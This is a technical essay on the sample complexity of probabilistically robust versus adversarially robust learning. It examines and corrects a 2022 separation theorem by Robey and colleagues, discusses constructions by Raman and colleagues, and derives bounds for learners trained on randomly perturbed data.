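In the worst case, votes over RERM classifiers need no more examples than ordinary learning, but a single adversarially trained model can need far more. In 2022, four years before the optimal bounds for votes appeared, Robey and colleagues argued that probabilistic robustness avoids the need for these extra examples. Their evidence is Proposition 4.2, stated in full as Proposition B.1 in the appendix, which is the source of the claim that probabilistic robustness can need exponentially fewer examples than adversarial training.

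### The theorem and its hypothesis class

Proposition B.1 assumes a measure μ that gives every single perturbation probability zero, such as the uniform measure on all shifts of length at most γ. For any threshold ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, it asserts that some hypothesis class needs a number of examples of order

log₂(1/ρ₀) / ε² at ρ = 0, and

1/ε² at every ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀.

Ordinary learning on the same class also needs on the order of 1/ε² samples. All three rates are for the agnostic case, so the comparison does not mix in realizable rates. Here, "needs" refers to the number of samples required for the lowest training risk in the class to come within ε of the lowest true risk, with high probability.

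Robey and colleagues build the class by adapting the construction of Montasser and colleagues. They replace its isolated error points with small regions, because isolated points do not count at ρ = 0 under a continuous measure. They set m = ⌈log₂(1/ρ₀)⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up, and choose m inputs, called centres, whose sets of perturbed versions do not overlap. The class has one hypothesis h_b for each string b of m bits. For each position i where b has a 1, h_b assigns the label 0 on one small region around the i-th centre. It assigns the label 1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a region, and each region has probability at most ρ₀/m.

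For ρ₀ = 0.25 this gives m = 3 and eight hypotheses. Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line, the perturbations are all shifts of at most 1, equally likely, and the centres are 0, 10 and 20. Four of the eight strings have a 1 in the first position, so the interval from −1 to 1 must hold four regions. The same is true of the intervals around 10 and 20. Each region may fill up to 0.25/3, or about 0.083, of its interval. If each fills 0.08, the four together take up 0.32 of the interval, so they fit easily, and none of them has to contain the centre.

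The last two columns of the table give each hypothesis's losses on the examples (0, 1), (10, 1) and (20, 1), in that order.

| String b | Where h_b assigns the label 0 | Losses at ρ = 0 | Losses at ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | nowhere | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 100 | a region near 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 010 | a region near 10 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 001 | a region near 20 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
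| 110 | regions near 0 and 10 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 101 | regions near 0 and 20 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 011 | regions near 10 and 20 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 111 | regions near all three | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

At ρ = 0, a single region of positive probability is enough to give a loss of 1, so the losses of h_b reproduce the string b. All eight patterns occur, so the loss class shatters the three examples. It cannot shatter four, because that would take sixteen hypotheses, so its VC dimension is exactly 3. The same argument gives m in general.

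At ρ = 0.25 the hypotheses are indistinguishable. Whatever the input, h_b assigns the label 0 to at most 0.08 of its perturbations, because the interval around an input comes near only one centre. If the true label is 1, every hypothesis is within the tolerance and has loss 0. If the true label is 0, every hypothesis is wrong on at least 0.92 of the perturbations and has loss 1. (Robey and colleagues do not need the centres to be far apart. Their limit of ρ₀/m per region keeps the total within ρ₀ even if an input's perturbations reach all m regions of a hypothesis.)

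The ordinary loss class has VC dimension 1, for the same reason as in the construction with error points.

Robey and colleagues also give the loss class dimension 1 when ρ is at least ρ₀. Since the losses are identical, the class contains a single function and has dimension 0. This correction doesn't change the 1/ε² rate. Every hypothesis has the same true risk, Pr[y = 0], and the same training risk, the share of training examples with label 0, and estimating a probability from a frequency takes order log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

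The upper limit of 1 − ρ₀ on the tolerance is necessary. Suppose ρ = 0.95 in the example and the input 0 has label 0. A hypothesis with a region near 0 is wrong on 92% of the perturbations, which is within the tolerance, while a hypothesis without one is wrong on all of them. The losses on the three centres with label 0 are therefore the string b with its bits flipped, and the loss class has dimension 3 again. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, omits the limit. It restates the theorem from the first draft of February 2022, for ρ₀ up to 0.3 and every ρ ≥ ρ₀, with a proof that treats the loss on label-0 examples as the same for all hypotheses. The error matters little in practice, because nobody would call a classifier robust if it may err on 95% of perturbations.

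### How large the gap is

The ratio between the two sample sizes in the theorem is about m, the ratio of the VC dimensions that Robey and colleagues assign to the loss classes. The value of m is 8 at ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 at ρ₀ = 10^(−6), and reaching 100 would require a threshold of about 10^(−30). Even these ratios overstate the difference between the full bounds behind the theorem, which are of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε², where D is the dimension of the loss class, because both bounds include the same log(1/δ) term. With δ = 0.01 and natural logarithms, the expression is about 4.6 times as large for D = 21 as for D = 1.

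An exponential gap would normally mean that one learner needs about m examples where the other needs about 2^m. The old upper bound for robust votes was exponential in this sense, since it could grow like 2^d. Here the larger sample size is m times the smaller, and it grows only logarithmically as a function of ρ₀. The tolerance is exponentially small, since a learner has to ignore only about a 2^(−m) share of the perturbations to save a factor of m in data. A guarantee covering all but a millionth of the perturbations can therefore behave very differently from one covering all of them. The thesis does not use the word "exponentially" when it discusses the theorem.

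The logarithm log₂(1/ρ₀) comes from how Robey and colleagues choose m, the number of centres, which they tie to the threshold. The proof requires only that each region has positive probability and that the regions fit within the available perturbations, so smaller regions leave room for more centres. With ρ₀ still at 0.01, m could be 1,000. Each centre then needs 2^999 regions, and if each region has probability 2^(−1000), together they fill half of the available perturbations. Every hypothesis still errs on far less than 1% of the perturbations of any input, so the loss class has dimension 0 at ρ = 0.01, while its dimension at ρ = 0 is 1,000. Since m can be any number, the gap between the two dimensions has no upper limit at a fixed threshold.

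With finitely many perturbations, m is limited, because 2^(m−1) separate regions require at least that many perturbations. For 100 equally likely perturbations, m can be at most 7, in line with the d log k bound for finite perturbation sets. The limit helps little for digital images. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, Robey and colleagues let each of 3,072 pixel values change by up to 8 steps out of 255. If changes are rounded to whole steps, each value has up to 17 options and each image has up to 17^3072 perturbations, so m could still exceed 12,000.

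The dimension drops abruptly when the tolerance reaches the probability of each region. In the example with three centres, each region has probability 0.08, so a tolerance of 0.05 changes nothing, while a tolerance of 0.08 removes every difference between the hypotheses. The theorem therefore depends on fixing the tolerance first and then building a class whose regions have probability no greater than that tolerance.

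### A class that can be learned without data

The string 000 belongs to a hypothesis that assigns the label 1 everywhere. This constant hypothesis undermines the theorem's claim about learning.

At ρ = 0, no hypothesis in the class has a lower loss than the constant hypothesis on any example. If the label is 1, the constant hypothesis is right on every perturbation and has loss 0. If the label is 0, every hypothesis in the class has loss 1, because each assigns 1 to most perturbations of every input. So no hypothesis in the class has a lower risk than the constant one on any distribution. The same reasoning applies to the worst-case robust loss. A learner can therefore match the benchmark exactly by outputting the constant hypothesis without looking at any data. Under the usual definition of sample complexity, adversarially robust learning on this class needs zero examples, for every m.

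Ordinary learning on the same class does need data. Suppose every input is the same point inside the region of h_100, and the label is 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The constant hypothesis is better in the first case and h_100 in the second, and telling the cases apart takes order 1/ε² examples. An adversarially robust learner doesn't need to tell them apart, because under the robust loss every hypothesis fails whenever the label is 0. Adversarially robust learning therefore needs less data than ordinary learning on this class, which Robey and colleagues use to show that it needs more.

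Proposition B.1 instead concerns the convergence of the lowest training risk to the lowest true risk, but the constant hypothesis removes the gap there too. It does at least as well as every other hypothesis in the class on every example, so it always has the lowest training risk, which is the share of training examples with label 0. The lowest true risk is Pr[y = 0]. A frequency differs from its probability by order 1/√N, so order log(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough at ρ = 0 regardless of m, without the factor log₂(1/ρ₀).

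The proof depends on Lemma B.2, which contains an error. The lemma states that the number of examples needed for the two lowest risks to agree lies between two constant multiples of (D + log(1/δ))/ε². The upper bound is sound, since it follows from uniform convergence. For the lower bound, Robey and colleagues cite a theorem in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. That theorem concerns ordinary classification, where the points of a shattered set can carry any labels, so every hypothesis is the best one for some labelling. Under the robust loss of this class, all hypotheses have the same loss on a point labelled 0. Their losses can differ only on points labelled 1, where the constant hypothesis never does worse than the others, so the learner can always choose it even though the loss class is rich.

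The gap does exist for uniform convergence. Suppose the m centres are equally likely and all have label 1. After N examples, each centre's frequency typically differs from 1/m by about 1/√(mN), and roughly half the centres have appeared less often than expected. Some string b has 1s at exactly those centres. The training risk of h_b is lower than its true risk by the sum of these centres' shortfalls in frequency, which is about (m/2) · 1/√(mN), or ½√(m/N). Bringing this below ε takes order m/ε² examples. At ρ ≥ ρ₀ all hypotheses have the same risk, and order log(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough.

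Uniform convergence matters for certifying an arbitrary hypothesis from its training score. It can also matter for RERM, which on this class may have to choose between many hypotheses with equal training risk. With eight equally likely centres and a training set that includes only five of them, a hypothesis with regions near the other three has no training errors but a robust risk of 3/8. If RERM always resolves ties in the worst way, its expected risk after N examples is the expected probability of the unseen centres, (1 − 1/m)^N. It then needs about m ln(1/ε) examples to reach a risk of ε, which is 24 for m = 8 and ε = 0.05. Unequal probabilities can raise the number to order m/ε. A rule that prefers the constant hypothesis in a tie needs no examples. The 2022 class therefore does show that adversarial training can need more examples as m grows if it resolves ties badly, but the number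 scales with m/ε rather than the theorem's m/ε².

These problems do not seem to have drawn a published correction or reply, and the thesis repeats both the theorem and the lemma.

### A modified class on which single models fail

A gap for proper learners returns if the class uses 3m centres instead of m and keeps only the hypotheses whose strings contain exactly m ones. This excludes the constant hypothesis. For m = 1, the remaining strings are 100, 010 and 001. They give the earlier example of h_A, h_B and h_C, with regions in place of error points.

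At ρ = 0, the argument with 3m points applies unchanged because each region has positive probability and so produces a loss. A proper learner with m examples can therefore fail on this class, even in the realizable case. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) prove this for regions of positive probability in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, and their class at ρ = 0 is the same as this one.

For ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, nothing changes from the original class. If each region has probability below ρ₀/m, every hypothesis has loss 0 on examples with label 1 and loss 1 on examples with label 0, so any member of the class is optimal and a proper learner needs no data. The class still has VC dimension 1, so ERM learns it from order log(1/δ)/ε² examples in the agnostic case. This separates adversarial robustness from probabilistic robustness for learners that output a single member of the class,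 as RERM and PRERM do.

Proposition B.1 also holds as stated for the modified class. Let all 3m centres be equally likely, with label 1. Every hypothesis errs at exactly m of them at ρ = 0, so every hypothesis has true risk 1/3. The hypothesis with the lowest training risk has its regions near the m centres that appeared least often, and for large N its training risk is typically below 1/3 by roughly 0.6√(m/N). The lowest training risk and the lowest true risk therefore agree to within ε only after order m/ε² examples. About that many also suffice, up to the log(1/δ) term, because the class has fewer than 7^m hypotheses. Setting m to about log₂(1/ρ₀) gives the rate in the theorem, and a larger m gives a larger gap.

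The separation can be infinite if we join the classes for groups of 3, 6, 9 and more centres, as in the construction with error points. There, each hypothesis mislabels the inputs of every other group. Mislabelling single points would have no effect here at ρ = 0, so we reserve one more small region near each centre, where every hypothesis from another group assigns 0.

The joined class still has VC dimension 1, because in each of the following cases a pair of points can't receive all four label patterns. Two points in reserved regions of different groups never both get the label 1, because only members of a group assign 1 on its reserved regions and no hypothesis belongs to two groups. The other cases pair a point in a reserved region with one in an ordinary region, where only one hypothesis, h_b, assigns 0. If both points lie in the same group, h_b assigns 1 to the reserved point, so they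 never both get 0. If they lie in different groups, h_b assigns 0 to both, so the ordinary point never gets 0 while the reserved point gets 1.

At ρ = 0, no proper learner can learn the joined class from a finite number of examples. When the centres are far apart and every region is smaller than ρ₀, each hypothesis errs on less than a fraction ρ₀ of the perturbations of any input with label 1. All hypotheses therefore again have identical losses for ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, so a learner needs no examples.

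Fewer samples suffice only because the target is weaker. On a distribution over 2m of the 3m centres, a learner that picks a hypothesis from the single-group class without data has probabilistically robust risk 0 at ρ₀. The hypothesis's worst-case robust risk can be as high as 1/2, if all m of its regions lie near centres in the distribution's support. A proper learner at ρ = 0 needs data to avoid choosing such a hypothesis.

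### Improper learners

An improper learner can output the constant classifier even when it is not in the class. For both the modified class and the joined one, the constant classifier has loss 0 on every example with label 1, and every hypothesis in the class has loss 1 on every example with label 0, so the constant classifier meets the adversarial benchmark with no data. The infinite sample complexity at ρ = 0 applies only to learners that must return a member of the class.

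Raman and colleagues nevertheless described the 2022 result more broadly, writing in their introduction that the sample complexity of probabilistic robustness can be "exponentially smaller than what is required for (improper) learning under adversarial robustness". They also say that proper learning under adversarial robustness is impossible for the classes involved. Neither claim holds for the class in the 2022 proof, which is finite, so RERM learns it from finitely many examples, and which contains the constant hypothesis. For the joined class, proper learning is impossible, but the claim about improper learning still fails.

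General bounds rule out the claim if it is read as covering improper learners, without using the constant classifier. All of these classes have VC dimension 1, so the agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri is of order (1 + log(1/δ))/ε² for all m and ρ₀.

In the realizable case, the 2019 bound already ruled out such a gap. It depends on d·d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension, and the general limit that Montasser cites gives d* ≤ 3 when d = 1. For the 2022 class and the single-group modified class, d* is 1, because no two hypotheses label the same point 0. The bound is then of order (1/ε) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε, again without m. So an improper learner whose sample size does not depend on the number of centres was available three years before Proposition B.1.

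The 2026 bounds go further because they cover classes of any VC dimension. For improper learners, they rule out any class like the one Proposition B.1 describes, where probabilistic robustness needs as much data as ordinary learning and adversarial robustness needs much more. A large gap between the two robust goals remains possible only on a class where probabilistic robustness needs much less data than ordinary learning.

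Robey and colleagues also list among their contributions that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ERM, without limiting the claim to particular classes. Their theorem cannot support a claim this general, because it covers only one specially built class for each threshold. Raman and colleagues treated whether proper learning is always possible under probabilistic robustness as an open question, and found classes of VC dimension 1 on which it is not.

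## Hypothesis classes on which probabilistic robustness is no easier

In the class behind the 2022 separation, no hypothesis errs on more than a share ρ₀ of an input's perturbations when the label is 1, so these errors don't count at tolerance ρ₀. Raman and colleagues changed the construction so that every hypothesis already errs on the full share the tolerance allows, and any further error counts as a failure. They proved that for every ρ in [0, 1) there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner, PRERM included, can learn at tolerance ρ, however many examples it is given. The proof uses ordinary perturbations, namely all shifts of length less than γ in a standard norm, with the uniform measure.

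### A shared region that uses up the tolerance

As in the 2022 class, there are m centres whose sets of perturbed versions do not overlap, and one hypothesis h_b for each string b of m bits. Around each centre, Raman and colleagues reserve a region of measure exactly ρ that every hypothesis labels 0. If b has a 1 in position i, h_b also assigns 0 to a small region of its own near the i-th centre. Each h_b labels all other points 1.

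At a centre labelled 1, a hypothesis whose bit is 0 errs on exactly a fraction ρ of the perturbations, which is within the tolerance, so its loss is 0. A hypothesis whose bit is 1 errs on slightly more than ρ, so its loss is 1.

As an example, suppose ρ = 0.1, the two centres are at 0 and 10 on a line, and all shifts of at most 1 are equally likely. The shared region around 0 can consist of two pieces, from −0.3 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.3, which together fill 0.2 of an interval of length 2, a share of 0.1. h_10 and h_11 each need a small region near 0, for example from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.10 to 0.14, each of which adds 0.02 to the share. The arrangement around 10 is the same, with small regions for h_01 and h_11.

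| String b | Share of errors at 0 | Share of errors at 10 | Losses at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0, 1 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1, 1 |

All four patterns of loss occur, so the loss class shatters the two examples. With m centres, the loss class shatters m examples. The hypothesis class still has VC dimension 1, like the 2022 class. This is because every hypothesis labels every point in a shared region 0, so no such point can belong to a shattered pair.

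The construction also works when ρ is large. At ρ = 0.99, every hypothesis misclassifies at least 99% of the perturbations of each centre, and the small regions fit into the remaining 1%. Such a class has no practical use, but it shows that proper learning can be impossible even with a tolerance this large.

### From a rich loss class to the failure of every proper learner

Like the constant hypothesis in the 2022 class, h_00 never does worse than the others on the two centres, so a learner could choose it without data. Raman and colleagues therefore use 3m centres and keep only the hypotheses whose strings contain exactly m ones. Each remaining hypothesis fails at exactly m centres. The 3m-point argument of Montasser and colleagues then applies with the probabilistic loss in place of the robust loss, so a proper learner with m examples can fail on this class even in the realizable case.

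The proof again joins the classes for groups of 3, 6, 9 and more centres to rule out every sample size at once. Each hypothesis also assigns 0 to one extra region near every centre outside its own group, so its share of errors near each of those centres exceeds ρ. The joined class still has VC dimension 1.

On some of these classes, adversarial robustness is the easier goal for a single model. In the example on a line, the shared region has a piece on each side of the small regions. The perturbations of any input fill an interval of length 2, much longer than the stretch that holds all these regions, so an interval that reaches a small region also contains at least one whole piece of the shared region. If the label is 1, every hypothesis errs on that piece. If the label is 0, every hypothesis errs where the interval extends into the area that all of them label 1. All hypotheses therefore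 have the same robust loss on every example, and a proper learner matches the adversarial benchmark with no data. The same holds for the joined class if the extra regions also lie between the two pieces. For probabilistic robustness at ρ = 0.1, no number of examples is enough.

This reverses the 2022 gap, again because the benchmarks differ. Every hypothesis has a robust risk of 1 on the centres, so the adversarial learner only has to match the worst possible risk, while the probabilistically robust learner has to match a risk of 0.

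### Why this is compatible with the 2022 separation

Robey and colleagues proved that allowing a tolerance makes learning easy on some hypothesis class, and Raman and colleagues proved that it does not on another.

A single class can illustrate both results. Suppose the shared regions have measure 0.1 and the other regions have measure 0.02 or less. At ρ = 0.1, no proper learner can learn the joined class. At ρ = 0.12, every hypothesis is within the tolerance on every example with label 1, so its loss there is 0. On every example with label 0, every hypothesis errs on at least 88% of the perturbations, so its loss is 1. A learner therefore needs no examples, because all hypotheses have the same loss.

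However, slightly increasing the tolerance does not always make proper learning possible. A group of centres is hard for every tolerance from the measure of its shared region up to, but not including, that measure plus the measure of one small region. For each m, we can build a sequence of groups whose ranges cover all tolerances in [0, 1). If the extra regions are at least as large as the small ones, the union of all these groups is a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn at any ρ in [0, 1).

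### The jump in the loss

The difficulty comes from the jump in the loss at ρ, which means two hypotheses that err almost equally often can have opposite losses. If ρ is 0.10, for example, a hypothesis that misclassifies a 0.10 share of an example's perturbations has a loss of 0 on that example, while one that misclassifies a 0.1001 share has a loss of 1.

The same classes would be easy to learn if the loss had no jump and were simply the share of perturbations that a hypothesis gets wrong. For any fixed perturbation g, the errors at g(x) form an ordinary loss class of VC dimension at most d, so N examples are enough to estimate every hypothesis's error rate to within order √(d/N). The average share of errors is the average of these rates over g, so its largest estimation error across hypotheses is at most the average, over g, of the largest error for each perturbation. Order d/ε² examples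 are therefore enough for uniform convergence of the average share, up to a log(1/δ) term, however many perturbations there are.

In the construction with 3m centres and ρ = 0.1, consider a distribution over 2m of the centres. The best hypothesis errs on a 0.10 share of the perturbations at each centre. The worst errs on 0.12 at half of the centres and 0.10 at the other half, so its average is 0.11, only 0.01 higher. Under the probabilistic loss, however, the worst hypothesis has risk 1/2, because 0.12 exceeds ρ, while the best has risk 0.

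As m grows, the small regions must shrink so that enough of them fit around each centre, and the differences in average share can become arbitrarily small. A loss that rises gradually over a range of shares would limit their effect, and guarantees against a stricter benchmark rely on this.

The jump is a problem only if many hypotheses have error shares close to ρ and those shares vary independently from input to input. Thresholds on a line have the same jump, but their loss class has VC dimension 1 at every tolerance. It is unclear which of the two cases trained networks resemble, since a class in which every hypothesis has an error share of exactly ρ at infinitely many inputs is highly artificial.

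### Finitely many perturbations

Proper learning is always possible when d is finite and the number of perturbations k is too. Raman and colleagues prove that PRERM then succeeds at every tolerance with order

(d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, in the agnostic case and with the benchmark at the same ρ. The bound follows from uniform convergence, because the loss class has VC dimension of order d log k at most.

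The bound limits the sample sizes that the construction covers. With 100 equally likely perturbations and ρ = 0.1, the shared region takes up 10 of them at each centre and leaves 90 for the small regions. For m = 3 there are 9 centres, and each needs 28 small regions, one for every hypothesis that fails there. For m = 4 each centre needs 165, more than the 90 available. The argument therefore shows failure only for learners given at most three examples. With a million perturbations, the limit rises to eight examples.

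The exception matters little for the CIFAR-10 images in the 2022 experiments, where log k is about 8,700 and the bound is thousands of times larger than the ordinary rate.

### Improper learners at the same tolerance

The negative result does not extend to improper learners. In the example with ρ = 0.1 and small regions of measure at most 0.02, the classifier that always predicts 1 needs no data to meet the benchmark on every distribution, for the same reason as in the modified 2022 class. For tolerances of 1/2 or more, this classifier may miss the benchmark when some labels are 0, but it still has zero risk on the distributions in the proof, where all labels are 1. A majority vote over three different hypotheses from the right group also works on those distributions. No two of the hypotheses share a small region, so the vote errs only on the shared regions, which is exactly within the tolerance.

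This suggests that votes might learn every class of finite VC dimension at an unchanged tolerance, as they do for adversarial robustness, but the 2026 proofs do not carry over directly. In the counting proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri, an example's witness is the perturbation on which the vote errs. The proof relies on each RERM hypothesis being correct at the witness of every example kept in its training subset. A PRERM hypothesis that fits such an example is only guaranteed to be correct on a share of at least 1 − ρ of the perturbations, so it may err at the witness. Montasser uses the same property of RERM when replacing each input with one fixed perturbation of it. PRERM may misclassify that perturbation for every training example, so the resulting ordinary learning problem is no longer guaranteed to be free of training errors.

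Drawing the witness at random from μ does not help. If the vote fails on an unseen example, it errs on a share of perturbations just above ρ, and at least half of the voters err on each of these. This guarantees only that voters trained without the example err on an average share of at least about ρ/2, while voters trained with it may err on a share of up to ρ. The proof works only if errors are more common without the example than with it, which these bounds do not establish.

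A majority vote can also fail at an input where each of its classifiers passes. Suppose an input's perturbations include three disjoint parts, each of measure 0.05. The first classifier errs on parts 1 and 2, the second on parts 2 and 3, and the third on parts 1 and 3. Each classifier errs on 0.10 of the perturbations and so passes at ρ = 0.1. But two of the three classifiers are wrong on each part, so the vote errs on 0.15 and fails. This cannot happen under the worst-case definition, because if every classifier is right on every perturbation, so is their vote.

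At ρ = 0, the counting proof still works in the realizable case. The vote fails on a retained example only if it errs there on a set of positive measure, while each hypothesis that fits the example errs there on a set of measure zero at most. Since there are finitely many hypotheses, the union of their error sets also has measure zero, and we can choose a witness outside it. The rest of the proof still holds, so on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough.

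For ρ > 0 and infinitely many perturbations, there seems to be no published upper bound for improper learners when the benchmark uses the same ρ. Raman and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2022, and the two papers of 2026 treat only worst-case robustness. As with adversarial robustness, the lower bounds for ordinary learning still apply in the worst case over μ, because μ may put all its probability on "no change". The optimal sample size over all classes of VC dimension d could therefore be as small as the ordinary rate, but no published result seems to show that it is finite.

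## Conditions under which probabilistic robustness costs little more than ERM

For some hypothesis classes, no sample size is enough for PRERM when its benchmark uses the same tolerance ρ as its guarantee. The problem becomes tractable if the benchmark is stricter than the guarantee. For example, the learner may be allowed to err on 10% of an input's perturbations while it is compared with hypotheses that err on at most 5%. In the simplest case, the benchmark hypothesis makes almost no errors, and ERM on randomly perturbed data is enough.

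### One random perturbation per example

For a hypothesis h and an example (x, y), let s be the share of perturbations of x that h misclassifies. Then R_ρ(h) is the probability that s exceeds ρ. Let A(h) be the average of s over fresh examples.

Suppose some hypothesis in the class has A(h) = 0, so for almost every input it is right on all perturbations except perhaps a set of measure zero. For each training example, the learner draws one perturbation g from μ, replaces x with g(x) and keeps the label. It then runs ERM on the N perturbed examples.

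1. The perturbed examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and the ordinary risk of h on that distribution is exactly A(h).
2. Some hypothesis has zero risk there, so this is a realizable problem of ordinary learning. ERM outputs a hypothesis ĥ with A(ĥ) ≤ ε′ from order (d log(1/ε′) + log(1/δ))/ε′ examples.
3. Inputs with s > ρ have probability R_ρ(ĥ), and each contributes more than ρ to the average. Hence A(ĥ) ≥ ρ·R_ρ(ĥ), or R_ρ(ĥ) ≤ A(ĥ)/ρ. This is Markov's inequality.
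4. With ε′ = ρε, the probabilistically robust risk is at most ε.

The number of examples is therefore of order

(d log(1/(ρε)) + log(1/δ)) / (ρε).

This bound is 1/ρ times the realizable bound for ERM, with a slightly larger logarithm. At ρ = 0.01, the learner needs about 100 times as many examples.

This is consistent with the impossibility of proper learning at an unchanged tolerance. In the construction that proves the impossibility, every hypothesis errs on at least a fraction ρ of the perturbations of every centre, so the average A(h) is at least ρ and Markov's inequality gives only the trivial bound R_ρ ≤ 1.

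The argument still works if the best hypothesis makes a few errors, but the bound multiplies their average share by 1/ρ. If the lowest average share in the class is at most ρε/2, the number of examples needed is of the same order. In the earlier threshold example, where x is uniform on [−1, 1] and shifts have length at most 0.1, the threshold at 0 has an average share of 0.025. Markov's inequality bounds its risk at ρ = 0.05 by 0.5, but the true risk is 0.09.

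This procedure can need about 1/ρ times as many examples as a learner that checks every perturbation of each example. Suppose ρ = 0.01 and a class has two hypotheses. The first is always right. The second errs on slightly more than 1% of the perturbations of certain inputs, and those inputs have a total probability of just over 0.05. The second hypothesis therefore errs on a perturbed training example with probability of about 0.0005. If ERM picks this hypothesis whenever both fit the data, it needs about 6,000 examples to exclude it with 95% confidence. The learner that checks every perturbation needs about 60.

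### Several perturbations of each example

Random perturbations are easier to obtain than labelled examples, so the learner can draw K of them for each of the N examples and run ERM on all NK perturbed copies. A hypothesis fails on an example if it errs on any of that example's K copies. The argument for finite perturbation sets then applies, and the class of these losses has VC dimension at most of order d log K.

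Some hypothesis fits all the perturbed copies, so ERM's output does too. With order (d log K · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, this output errs on at least one of K fresh perturbations of a fresh example with probability at most ε/2. If a hypothesis errs on more than a share ρ of an input's perturbations, it classifies K random ones all correctly with probability at most (1 − ρ)^K. For K = 1/ρ this is below 1/e ≈ 0.37, so it errs on at least one of them with probability at least 0.63. The probabilistically robust risk of ERM's output is therefore at most (ε/2)/0.63, which is less than ε.

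The number of labelled examples is now of order

(d log(1/ρ) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

At ρ = 0.01, the factor of 100 is replaced by log₂(1/ρ), which is about 6.6. The learner needs more computation, however, because it trains on 100 copies of each example.

In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) proved bounds with the same logarithmic dependence for a broader problem. For each input, an adversary chooses one of k distributions over perturbations, and the loss is the error rate under the worst of them. When k = 1, this loss is the share s. The learner draws m perturbations from each distribution, where m is on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε), and minimises the resulting estimate of the loss. In the agnostic case, it needs on the order of (d log(mk/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² labelled examples. The learner is proper, and the number of labelled examples it needs grows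 only logarithmically with m and k.

### Random perturbations and worst-case robustness

Random perturbation can also give a worst-case guarantee, but in high dimensions it may take far more data. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, analysed perturb-and-smooth, which perturbs each training example once at random, runs an ordinary learner, and relabels every point with the majority label among nearby points. Engineers had long used both the perturbing and the relabelling, and Ashtiani and colleagues gave what they believed was the first PAC guarantee for either.

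Their guarantee uses the same margin α between the radii r and (1 + α)r as their 2025 learner. It holds if some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk at radius (1 + α)r, and it requires on the order of d(1 + 1/α)^O(p)/ε samples, where p is the data dimension.

The exponential factor comes from the Markov argument. Suppose the training shifts are uniform over the larger ball and smoothing takes a majority over distance αr. If the smoothed classifier errs at a point z within r of x, the original hypothesis must err on at least half of the ball of radius αr around z. That ball lies inside the larger ball around x, which has radius (1 + α)r, and fills (α/(1 + α))^p of its volume, so the hypothesis errs on at least ½(α/(1 + α))^p of the perturbations of x. To exclude such errors, ρ must be slightly below this value, which makes 1/ρ about 2(1 + 1/α)^p. For α = 1, this is 2,048 in 10 dimensions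 and more than 10^30 in 100.

Drawing about 1/ρ perturbations per example replaces this factor with its logarithm, which is of order p log(1 + 1/α). The bound for the 2025 learner has the same term. But the number of perturbed copies is still exponential in p. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (2019) describes a similar obstacle for linear classifiers, whose margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. If the copies lie at random at distance r from the training points, fitting them guarantees a margin close to r only when the number of copies is exponential in the dimension.

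In high dimensions, a random shift is almost parallel to any fixed flat boundary. With p = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 images, only about 1% of random shifts of length r cross a flat boundary at distance 0.042r. A linear classifier can therefore be robust to these shifts at ρ = 0.01 even though a well-chosen shift 1/23 as long changes its answer.

### Losses that change gradually

Random perturbation with ERM minimises the average of s, the share of perturbations that cause an error. Raman and colleagues treat this as one of a family of losses that vary with s without jumping. A loss has Lipschitz constant L if changing s by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount. The loss s has L = 1. The loss min(s/ρ, 1), which rises linearly from 0 to 1 at s = ρ and then stays at 1, has L = 1/ρ. The probabilistic loss at tolerance ρ jumps from 0 to 1 at s = ρ, so it has no finite Lipschitz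 constant.

Raman and colleagues prove that minimising any such loss on the training examples brings its true value within ε of the lowest in the class, with order

(L²·d·ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. This holds for every perturbation set and every measure μ, in the agnostic case, and the learner is proper.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random noise. Assign each of the N training examples a sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a set F is the average, over these signs, of the largest value of

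(1/N) · Σ σ_i f(x_i, y_i)

that any f in F achieves. A single function has complexity 0, because its agreement with the signs averages out. A set that produces every pattern of 0s and 1s has complexity 1/2, because some function equals 1 exactly where the sign is +1. For losses between 0 and 1, the training and true averages of every function in F differ by at most twice the complexity plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/N), with probability at least 1 − δ. A small complexity therefore implies uniform convergence.

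Two steps bound the complexity of the loss.

1. By the contraction principle of Ledoux and Talagrand, applying a function with Lipschitz constant L multiplies the complexity by at most L. It is therefore enough to bound the complexity of the shares s.
2. Each share is an average over perturbations g. As in the earlier bound for the average share, it is therefore enough to consider one fixed g at a time, and the complexity is of order √(d ln(N/d)/N).

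Together these give a complexity of order L√(d ln(N/d)/N), which falls below ε once N reaches the stated size.

The first step makes the bound grow with L². Some growth with L is unavoidable for a loss such as L·s, because multiplying a loss by L multiplies every estimation error by L. But for losses between 0 and 1, we can avoid the L² factor by counting labellings, as in the argument with K copies.

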